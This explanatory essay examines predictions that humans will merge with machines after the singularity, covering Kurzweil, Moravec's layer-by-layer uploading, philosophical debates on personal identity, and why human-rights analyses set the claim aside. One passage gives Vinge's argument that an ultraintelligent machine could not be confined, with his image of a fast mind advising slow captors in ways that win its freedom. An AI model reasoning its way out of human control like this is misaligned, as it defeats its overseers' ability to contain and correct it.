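# The Technological Singularity and the Merging of Humans with Machines: The Claims, and Why Human-Rights Analyses of AI Set Them Aside

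## The merger claim and the terms of human-rights analysis

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines drive change so fast, or so deeply, that people can no longer foresee what comes next. Most accounts of it begin with artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability. Some writers add the merger claim, the prediction that people will join their brains or minds to machines with the help of such AI, through implanted devices, microscopic robots or the transfer of a mind to a computer. Many lawyers and researchers who assess AI against international human rights leave the merger claim out of their work.

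The inventor Ray Kurzweil states the merger claim plainly in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book. He expects AI to pass human-level intelligence by 2029. In the late 2030s, he predicts, robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries and wirelessly connect its top layer to extra "digital neurons" in remote computers. He expects human intelligence, no longer confined by the skull, to have grown a millionfold by 2045, a change he calls the Singularity.

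### Three steps

That passage contains three predictions: AI will far exceed human ability, that ability will soon yield technology that joins brains to machines, and people will adopt the technology and remain themselves. Kurzweil connects superhuman AI to brain robots through the general point that AI will speed up every field people apply it to, including medicine and manufacturing. He barely argues for the last prediction. He writes that merging will "radically enhance our humanity", which assumes that the enhanced beings are still us.

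Superhuman AI could arrive without ever leading to technology that merges humans with machines. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might come after human-level AI, holds that progress may well keep accelerating. But it warns that even AI far beyond human level might not be able to rearrange matter with nanobots or upload human brains. Even a brilliant designer still has to build a device and test it in living tissue, and physical or biological limits may prevent it from working.

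In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists four options for humans in a world with AI beyond human level: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Only integration involves merging with machines, and Chalmers favours it because he finds the others unattractive or unworkable. His argument gives people a reason to merge but does not show that they will be able to.

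Most people might also decline the technology even if it existed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagines in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that AI-driven research could produce "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" by 2035. He adds that many people will go on living much as before, while "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'", which is a far weaker claim than that humanity as a whole will merge with machines.

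The question of whether people would remain themselves after merging with machines is hardest to settle for uploading, which means copying or gradually transferring a mind from a brain to a computer. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three forms. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, record its neurons and their connections, and load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach themselves to single neurons. Each device learns to imitate its neuron, replaces it and moves on to another, until no biological neurons are left. Nondestructive uploading would leave the brain intact and read it with very fine-grained imaging, which Chalmers did not expect soon.

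It is uncertain whether an upload would be conscious. Chalmers thinks it would be. He considers a brain whose neurons are gradually replaced by parts that do exactly what the neurons did, so that the person behaves normally at every stage. If the resulting upload were not conscious, consciousness would have to vanish with the swap of one tiny part or fade without the person noticing. He finds both very hard to believe. Philosophers who hold that consciousness is essentially biological will not be persuaded, because they don't accept normal behaviour as good evidence that a machine is conscious.

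The upload might also be conscious but be a different person. Suppose the procedure spares the original brain, leaving a biological Dave and a digital one. It is natural to call the biological one Dave and the other a copy. But if the copy is not Dave while the original lives, it is hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into him. Destructive uploading then seems to kill Dave and leave a replica. One reply is that a person survives as whatever most closely continues him, so the copy counts as Dave once the original is gone. Dave's survival would then depend on what happens to something other than the copy. Chalmers leans towards optimism but admits that he would hesitate before uploading himself.

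The problem is less acute with Kurzweil's robots, because they add to a living brain rather than replace it. But if the digital part becomes vastly larger than the biological part, it may be unclear how much of the original person's thinking remains.

### What people mean by "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted the uses of the word "singularity" into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The accelerating-change school, in which he places Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce further ones. In its strong form, the view is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so people can predict the dates of future inventions fairly precisely.

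The event-horizon school, which he traces to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, treats the singularity as a limit on prediction. To predict where a chess computer such as Deep Blue will move, you must play at its level. By the same reasoning, nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do.

The intelligence-explosion school goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of the argument, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

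Yudkowsky points out that the mild versions of these views support one another while the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would disrupt. The merger claim is a forecast about life after superhuman AI, so a person who thinks such AI makes the future unforeseeable cannot consistently make it.

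Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for the intelligence explosion. He also describes a very strict sense, borrowed from mathematics, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. If machine designers take two years to produce successors that work twice as fast, the next round takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so there would be infinitely many generations within four years. As Chalmers says, physics as we know it rules this out, though growth might still continue a long way before it hit a limit. Genewein and colleagues observe that people now commonly apply the word to any rapid AI take-off, with or without a mathematical singularity.

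This looseness matters when reading the news of 2026. In July, Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), explained the milestone as AI that can improve itself. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund audience in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), the newsletter in which he published the speech, defines it as AI speeding up science and technology so much that humans struggle to keep up. Either statement could be true even if nobody ever connects a brain to a computer. At most, the statements are evidence about superhuman AI, not about the other two steps.

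### Merger as a route and merger as a product

Some writers expect brains and machines to be joined before superhuman AI appears, the reverse of the order described so far. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, names four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might appear. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so, biologists might improve the human intellect, or links between people and computers might become so close that the users could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. Vinge calls progress through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thinks it is very likely an easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

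On this picture, merger is a route to superintelligence. Kurzweil, and Altman in his 2025 essay, instead expect advanced AI to come first and make merger possible. Chalmers allows for either order. The order determines what counts as evidence. If merger is a route to superintelligence, better implants support the prediction whatever happens in AI laboratories. But if advanced AI has to come first, the prediction rests mainly on what a superintelligence could build and how soon, and today's implants are at most a starting point.

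A brain–computer interface here means a device that records from the brain or stimulates it and exchanges signals with a computer. Vinge uses "interface" much more broadly. He counts a researcher at a good workstation as an early case of amplification, and he suggests letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. By that standard, anyone who uses a chatbot has begun to merge with a machine, which makes the merger claim true but not very interesting.

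### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI performs one task or a small set of tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that it cannot adapt to new goals and contexts as a person can. The usual example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a scale that rates skill separately from breadth. On this scale, AlphaGo is narrow but ranks as a "virtuoso", the level of the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

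Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ on how capable the AI must be. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychological tests for humans and gives equal weight to ten abilities, including reasoning, memory, vision and speed. On its scale, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57% overall and zero for storing long-term memories. That score is more than a year old and is a poor guide to current models.

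OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects such definitions, also cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A model could pass one of these tests and fail another. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave physical abilities such as motor skills out of their scale, so a perfect score would not show that an AI could make a robot small enough to fit in a capillary.

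Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Chalmers suggests that it would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues compare it with large organisations rather than individuals. The merger claim depends more on superintelligence than on AGI, because merging requires technology that human experts have not managed to build.

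### Who owes what under human-rights law

A human-rights analysis of AI examines who is harmed and who is legally responsible. *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (Raso, Hilligoss et al., 2018), a report from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sets out the law that such an analysis relies on. That law is based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. The Declaration does not itself bind states, but Canada and many others hold that UN members must observe these rights because they have accepted the UN Charter, which is binding.

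Two 1966 treaties turn the Declaration into detailed obligations for the states that ratify them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights takes effect immediately on ratification. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires states to realise its rights progressively, as their resources allow.

People are the rights-holders, individually and in some cases as groups. The state is the main duty-bearer. It must respect rights in its own conduct and protect them from abuse by others within its jurisdiction, including companies. It keeps these duties when it hands a public service to a private firm.

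The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, published in 2011, set out a lesser responsibility for companies. A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and should try to prevent or reduce harm linked to it through business relationships. It should also routinely investigate its own risks and help to repair the damage it does. The Principles are not legally binding, and the state still has the duty to provide courts and other effective remedies.

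Raso and colleagues propose a two-stage method. An analyst first records how a field, such as criminal justice, already treats people's rights, and then asks what changes when AI enters it. If a court adopts software that scores defendants for risk, the analyst can identify the defendant, the right to a fair trial, the responsible state and the software's maker. For the brain robots predicted for the 2030s, the analyst cannot identify most of these, because there is no product, manufacturer or patient to examine. The analyst can still ask whether the harm is reasonably foreseeable, meaning likely enough, on present knowledge, that one can expect a duty-bearer to plan for it.

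### Leaving a claim out and rejecting it

An author can leave out the merger claim simply by limiting the scope of the analysis, but rejecting it requires an argument against at least one of its steps. Raso and colleagues say openly that they cover technologies in use or far along in development, and so do not discuss AGI. They reason that AI already making real decisions is the most likely to have discernible effects on rights. Someone could accept this reasoning whether they expected AGI within ten years or thought it impossible.

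The same analysis also leaves out self-driving vehicles and autonomous weapons, partly because others had already studied them more thoroughly, so omitting a topic does not necessarily imply doubt that it is real.

When authors say openly that they are leaving out the merger claim, critics can challenge that decision. Without believing that people will merge with machines, they can argue that the technology is further along than the authors assumed, or that states should prepare for grave events even when these are remote. Silence is harder to interpret, because an author who never mentions merger may think it impossible, too distant, or someone else's subject, or may not have thought about it.

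When Raso and colleagues set the scope of their analysis, they exclude AGI by name but do not mention merger. A reader might infer that merger is excluded too, since it is supposed to follow from AGI. That inference is fair for merger as a product of superintelligence, but not for merger as a route to it, because a surgeon can put an electrode in a brain without AGI.

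## 1958–1993: First accounts of superintelligent machines and human merger

The use of "singularity" for a turning point in human history goes back to *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician, who had died in 1957. Ulam, a friend of von Neumann, recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

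In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam applied the term to history, but he didn't mention computers or intelligence in his sentence. He also didn't make clear whether he or von Neumann chose the words, so writers who quote them as von Neumann's claim more than Ulam did. Vinge, citing the passage in 1993, thought von Neumann had ordinary technological progress in mind, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity.

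Other mathematicians were already writing about machines that would outdo people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser dates I. J. Good's first account of an intelligence explosion to 1959.

### Partnership until machines take over

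The psychologist Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, hoped that "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly". He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it depend on each other. The coupling would come from computers that responded fast enough for a person to think with them, not from surgery. In 1960 a commander who wanted a computer's help with a battle might frame the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and wait until the following week for 47 seconds of calculation, by which time the battle would be over.

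Licklider's evidence was a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching for information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures. To compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, he spent several hours putting the data into comparable form, because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that one person was a poor sample. In the partnership he proposed, people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the clerical work in between.

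Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he was willing to concede the distant future to them. A study group examining the Air Force's research needs had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left fifteen to use it, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", a range too wide to be much of a forecast. He was clear, however, that people and computers would work closely together before machines pulled ahead.

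In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

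Much of this follows from the definition, since a machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines. But it does not follow that each new design will be as large an improvement as the last, or will arrive sooner. Chalmers tried to close this gap in 2010 with a formal version of the argument. Good also dealt only briefly with how engineers would first reach ultraintelligence. He thought it fairly probable that if they could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

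He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. But he also expected it to be a very large artificial neural network that learned partly from reward and punishment and handled ordinary language with ease, which roughly describes today's leading systems.

Good was unsure whether an ultraintelligent machine would benefit people. He began his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building one early. He then estimated its value, starting from another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", since it might also make the human race redundant.

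Neither Good nor Licklider claimed that humans would merge with machines. Good thought the best intellectual work might come from people and computers working very closely together, but only until the ultraintelligent machine arrived. A chess player, for example, could leave routine calculation to a program. Good preferred to call this relationship "biomechanical" rather than "symbiotic". He even considered simulating every neuron in a human brain, at ten dollars per artificial neuron and a hundred billion dollars in all. He wanted to build an intelligent machine, and did not suggest that the simulation would continue anyone's life.

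### Moravec's reason for merging

In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) predicted that intelligent machines would outcompete people almost everywhere, since they would cost less to produce and maintain and would improve far faster. No country could opt out without losing to its rivals. He thought many people would find some comfort in machines carrying human culture forward, but he could not accept being left behind and wanted to merge with the machines himself.

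Moravec developed the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) says that a long life loses much of its point if people spend it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while the machines describe their discoveries in baby talk. He rejected genetic engineering because improved humans would still consist of protein and slow neurons. He thought moving a brain into a robot body would solve most physical problems but would not make the brain more intelligent, so he asked how to get the mind out of the brain.

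Moravec based his dates for human-level computers on a comparison with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina sends the brain about a million results ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions per result, which makes a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec compromised on a factor of 10,000. A computer would then need 10 trillion instructions per second to do the brain's work, about a million times the power of a desktop machine of the time. He estimated that the cost of computing fell by a factor of 1,000 every twenty years, so personal computers would reach that power in forty years.

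Even if the true factor were ten times larger than this compromise, the date would slip by less than seven years at that rate. The weak point is the assumption that raw processing power measures how close a machine is to a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, objected that scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do for such calculations to carry much weight. He also thought "equivalence" was the wrong notion, because a general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider's nervous system does would have to be vastly superior to the spider in other ways.

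### Replacing a brain, layer by layer

In Moravec's scenario, the patient lies awake on an operating table with a numbed skull. A computer beside the table is powerful enough to run a human mind but has no program. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. Magnetic scanning maps the chemistry of the top few millimetres in three dimensions, while tiny antennas pick up the pulses passing between neurons.

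The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how human brains are organised to write a program that models the scanned layer. The computer runs the program on the same inputs as the living tissue. The patient and surgeon then compare the model's output with the tissue's, and the surgeon adjusts the model until the two match almost perfectly.

The patient then gets a button that, while pressed, makes electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the tissue and send the model's signals to the neighbouring neurons. Releasing it restores the tissue's normal signals. The patient presses and releases it several times and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue still receives signals, but nothing responds to its output any more, and the surgeon cuts it away and removes it by suction.

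The surgeon's hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. Each new model exchanges signals with the earlier ones and with the remaining brain tissue. Eventually the skull is empty, but the patient has not lost consciousness or even a train of thought. When the surgeon lifts out the hand, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness and silence, the computer is connected to a new body, and the patient opens its eyes.

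In the 1978 version, the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons and uses tiny relays to switch between each clump and its model. Moravec estimated there that the brain has 40 billion neurons, so the surgeon would have to repeat the procedure 400 million times, which would take more than twelve years at one clump per second. Working in layers shortens the operation, but the surgeon must read and model far more tissue at once.

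The operation requires instruments that can read living neurons without damaging them and a nearly complete theory of the brain. Moravec expected machines more capable than people to supply both, and the surgeon in his account is a robot. Kurzweil's forecast puts events in the same order. But Moravec did not argue that superior intelligence would quickly produce a complete theory of the brain, or explain how it would avoid the need for slow experiments on living tissue.

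### Vinge's dates and his case for amplification

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and applied it to every route to such intelligence, with or without brain interfaces. As of December 2026, four years of that range remain.

Vinge also described how he might be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people assumed, and that the machines of 1992 might therefore fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex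 work of designing chips, and the singularity might never happen.

Vinge rejected Good's hope for a docile machine. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also did not think people could confine it. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the masters would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to come up with helpful advice that would also lead to the prisoner's freedom.

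This made it attractive to strengthen human minds instead, which Vinge expected to be easier anyway. He had fairly modest expectations, though, for direct links to the brain. Even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might give around a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and precisely place an enormous web of electrodes. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be much harder still. He thought it might have to be in place while the brain was forming, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos.

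Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but he admitted that he had not. Amplification might create a sinister elite. Humans also carry millions of years of evolved aggression, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human one. The argument for merging as a safety measure assumes that enhanced people would keep human values, but Vinge saw that some of those values are dangerous.

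He saw a difficulty even in the best future he could imagine, in which humans would become their own successors. A mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, "more like a repeating tape loop than a person", while one that kept growing might eventually feel it had nothing in common with its earlier self.

### Does the patient survive?

A person can believe that Moravec's operation would work exactly as described and still think that it kills the patient. The strongest reason to think the patient survives is that the change is gradual. Chalmers asks what would happen if surgeons replaced 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It seems implausible that any single month's work would kill him. But if Dave is the same person at the end of each month as at the beginning, then after a hundred months he is still there, with no biological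 brain left. A defender of uploading can then argue that if Dave survives a replacement that takes eight years, it is hard to see why he would die in one that takes a day, or a second. At that speed, gradual uploading looks much like destructive uploading.

The argument resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Taking away one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet taking away all of them does. The critic must either name a month in which Dave dies or accept a period in which there is no definite answer to whether he is alive. Many people find the second option bizarre when applied to themselves, but most ordinary concepts have unclear cases like this when things change slowly.

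Penrose thought the patient's awareness might gradually fade, and he found it easy to imagine that the patient wouldn't notice. The cerebral cortex works in subtle ways, so the patient might well not notice when a small part stopped contributing. As more of the brain disappeared, less of the conscious person would remain to notice anything. Chalmers finds this kind of unnoticed fading very hard to believe.

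Moravec's button cannot settle the disagreement, because it can show that the copying was accurate but not whether the upload is conscious or is the same person as the patient. If the model sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the old tissue would have sent, the patient will report feeling no difference, whatever has happened to the patient's experience. The finished upload will also remember lying down on the operating table and insist that it survived, even if it is an unconscious machine or a new person with Dave's memories.

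Penrose complained that Moravec took for granted the contested theory that the brain's activity is a computation and that any machine running the same computation would be conscious. If that theory is right, the surgery can work. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer might simulate a brain perfectly without being conscious of anything. If so, every test would succeed, but the operation would replace a person with an insentient robot. Penrose himself believed that conscious thought involves physical processes that no computation can reproduce. On this view, an ordinary computer could not model the brain adequately, and the surgeon's comparisons ought to reveal the mismatch. Because Penrose's view implies limits on what computers can do, the record of AI is relevant to it. Searle's view implies no such limits, so even the most capable AI would not count against it.

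In *Mind Children*, Moravec did not treat it as controversial that an artificial system could do everything the human nervous system does. He was more cautious in a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, where he acknowledged that there is "room for brilliant people to disagree" on this point.

### Copies

Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, responds to the objection that even a conscious upload is only a copy. The objection relies on what he calls body identity, the view that a person is the stuff their body is made of. He prefers pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." In *Mind Children* he supports this by noting that bodies replace their own atoms over a lifetime. This is good evidence that particular atoms don't matter. But a living body keeps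 working as a single organism while its atoms change, so the example supports gradual replacement more than it supports a scan that destroys the brain and rebuilds it elsewhere.

Moravec addresses duplicates by imagining a machine that scans a traveller, takes the body apart and sends the information to two receivers, each of which builds a new body. He holds that both arrivals are the traveller, comparing a person to a message, which remains one message however many copies are printed. The two become less alike as they have different experiences. Destroying one immediately would therefore lose nothing, since the other could still do everything the traveller might have done, but destroying one after a year would be murder.

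If both arrivals are the traveller, then each is the same person as the other. But Moravec agrees that a year later they are two people, and two people cannot both be identical to one. He avoids the contradiction by saying that anyone who changes for long enough becomes a different person. By this standard, a woman who never uses the machine is also replaced by someone slightly different after a year of normal life, and "survival" means only that a close enough successor exists.

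The message comparison is also weaker than it looks, because sentences have no experiences. Nobody minds which copy of a sentence is thrown away. The two travellers do have experiences, and if someone burns one traveller's hand, the other feels nothing. Moravec thinks that if a person with a recent backup fears death, the fear is a leftover from evolution. That person could reply that only the backup will enjoy the years ahead.

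The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a more radical conclusion from similar cases. He imagined a machine that destroys his body while recording every cell, then sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy. Some people think Parfit would wake up on Mars, and others think he would be dead and a replica would wake up. Parfit believed that once both sides agree on what happens to the body, brain and memories, there is no further fact for them to disagree about.

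Parfit went on to argue that people concerned with survival should care about the continuity of their memories, intentions and character, not about identity. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and each half can support his whole mind. Two people wake up with his memories and character, and they can't both be him. Yet if only one transplant had worked, he would have regarded himself as saved, and it seems absurd that a second success should amount to death. Psychological continuity can connect one person to two successors, and it can be stronger or weaker.

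If he is right, the puzzle about Dave and his digital copy matters much less. An upload might give Dave nearly everything he has reason to want from survival, even if it is not strictly Dave. But the same view makes heavy enhancement look worse, because every large change weakens continuity of character. A faithful upload that then multiplied its intelligence could end up with very little connection to the original person.

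### Schneider's case against merging

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that people who hope to survive by merging with machines are taking a gamble, because no settled theory of the person supports that hope. An essay in Nautilus describes the main views her case depends on. The psychological continuity view is that a person is an overall psychological configuration, which Kurzweil calls a "pattern". Brain-based materialism is the view that a person is essentially their body and brain. The no-self view is that the self is an illusion and there is nobody there to survive.

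If brain-based materialism is true, replacing a person's neurons with chips is fatal, even if it is done gradually. The psychological continuity view allows a person to survive a change of material, but an enhancement that transforms how they think could break the configuration that makes them who they are. Duplicates are also a problem for this view, since two copies can share a pattern and still be two people. On the no-self view, merging may be interesting, but it can't be a way for anyone to live on.

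Ordinary judgements do not settle whether personal identity depends on the body or brain, or on memories. *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity* asks the reader to imagine losing every memory before someone tortures the resulting amnesiac. Anyone who thinks the pain would still be theirs is judging identity by the body or brain, because the memories are gone. Yet the same person may well feel, when imagining the robot surgeon's operation, that the patient goes wherever the memories go.

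A critic in The New Atlantis thinks people who believe in uploading have brought back the soul under another name, and compares them to a voodoo priest who traps a soul in a doll. Moravec had partly accepted this point in 1986, when he wrote that pattern identity has clear dualistic implications, since a mind that can move between machines has some independence from all of them. But he did not think the pattern could exist without matter to carry it, which separates his view from the traditional belief in a soul. The comparison applies more strongly to another of his proposals, a portable computer that watches someone all their life, learns to imitate them and takes over when they die. Such a device would copy behaviour, but Moravec's own definition of identity requires the process inside the head, which even an excellent mimic might not reproduce.

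Schneider's argument is strongest against procedures that replace the brain or remake the mind. An implant that leaves the brain intact and restores movement or speech is compatible with both brain-based materialism and psychological continuity.

### What depends on the answer

Moravec wanted to merge so that he could personally take part in a world run by superior machines. If the operation preserves the patient, it makes this possible, and a person could reasonably accept a high risk in exchange. If it replaces the patient, the surgeon has killed a consenting adult and built a successor that wrongly remembers the patient's life as its own. If everyone in a society had such an operation, what Chalmers calls integration would be voluntary extinction, with only the successors remaining.

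Some people would be content to see uploads as their descendants, since a parent can care how a child's life goes without being the same person as the child. But proponents of merger claim that people will remain themselves, not only that they will have descendants.

Moravec's own account of life after the transfer casts doubt on that promise. The uploaded mind speeds itself up a thousandfold, then alters its capacity for boredom so that it can bear the extra time, and then enlarges its memory. It begins to exchange memories and skills with others. In the long run, he wrote, "you will remember mostly other people's experiences", and the idea of a separate "you" becomes blurred. In his theory a person is a pattern, and this pattern does not last, so a successful operation might preserve patients for a while and still lead to a world in which none of them survive.

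The answer also determines how the law should treat copies. If two uploads both remember signing the same mortgage and marrying the same man, a court must decide whether one, both or neither is bound. On Moravec's view, whether deleting a spare copy kills someone depends on how long the copy has been running.

Some people might merge with a machine gradually, without facing a single, obvious decision. In one alternative that Moravec describes, surgeons cut the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain and connect the ends to a computer. At first the computer only passes messages between the halves. It then learns to imitate them, adds messages of its own, and takes over one function after another as the brain fails with age. If brain-based materialism is true, the patient dies in the ordinary way at the end, while the computer keeps talking to the family in the patient's voice.

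## 1999–2026: Kurzweil's dated forecast and its record

Ray Kurzweil predicts specific years, whereas Vinge gave a 25-year range for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set the Singularity at 2045. He has kept both dates, repeating them in the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

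His dates for joining brains to machines have been less stable. The 1999 book predicted that engineers would perfect high-bandwidth connections to the brain by 2029, but it put the general merger of human and machine thinking at the end of the century. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, thought robots the size of blood cells would be viable by 2030 and scan brains from inside the capillaries. In his 2024 account, the robots that connect the brain to remote computers arrive in the late 2030s. His estimate of the gain in intelligence also varies. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critique of his ideas, quotes his claim that merging will multiply human intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045. His 2024 account puts the gain at a millionfold.

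### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that evolution, first in biology and then in technology, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so its pace should grow exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. He adds that success attracts money, which raises the growth rate itself.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. In the 2001 essay he plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. The trend continued across five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so it did not depend on any one of them.

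He explains the trend with a small mathematical model, in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W increases at a rate proportional to V because better computers help engineers design the next ones. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, producing a "double exponential".

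Kurzweil makes a slip in his algebra here. His printed solution puts the square of time in the exponent, which gives slower growth than a double exponential. Solved correctly, his equations give the double exponential he describes, which is also the form of the curve he fits to the historical data.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that discoveries never get harder. If a doubling of knowledge also doubles the computing each discovery takes, the added difficulty cancels out the added computing power, and knowledge grows by the same amount every year. Whether the model produces an explosion or steady progress therefore depends on how quickly discoveries get harder, and the historical price of computers does not show this for other fields.

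Kurzweil extends the law to technology in general, and predicts that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He assumes that the pace doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at the pace it reaches by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. The sum is correct, but nobody can measure a year of progress across medicine, transport and computing together. His date of 2045 depends instead on calculations per second per dollar, which can be measured.

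### The sum behind 2045

The 2005 book compares the computing power that people will manufacture in one year of the mid-2040s with the power of all human brains.

| Quantity | Figure in the book | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second to match one brain | 10¹⁶ | Scaled up from models of small brain regions, then rounded up |
| Number of people | 10¹⁰ | Rounded up from 6.1 billion in 2000 |
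| All human brains, calculations per second | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁰ |
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10²⁶ | Forecast for the mid-2040s |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10¹² | Assumed rise from over $10¹¹ in 2005 |
| Calculations per second added in a year | 10³⁵ | 10⁹ purchases of $1,000, each buying 10²⁶ |
| Ratio to all human brains | 10⁹ | 10³⁵ ÷ 10²⁶ |

The multiplication is correct. Population, 2005 spending and past computer prices are measured quantities. The other inputs are estimates or forecasts, and some are much less reliable than others.

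Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from models of small parts of it. Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated a piece of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, with 10,000 neurons. The simulation needed about 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. At that rate, a whole brain of 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵. A model of hearing gave 10¹⁴, and he chose 10¹⁶ to be cautious. The method assumes that the rest of the brain works much like the modeled parts, and that the models captured everything that matters.

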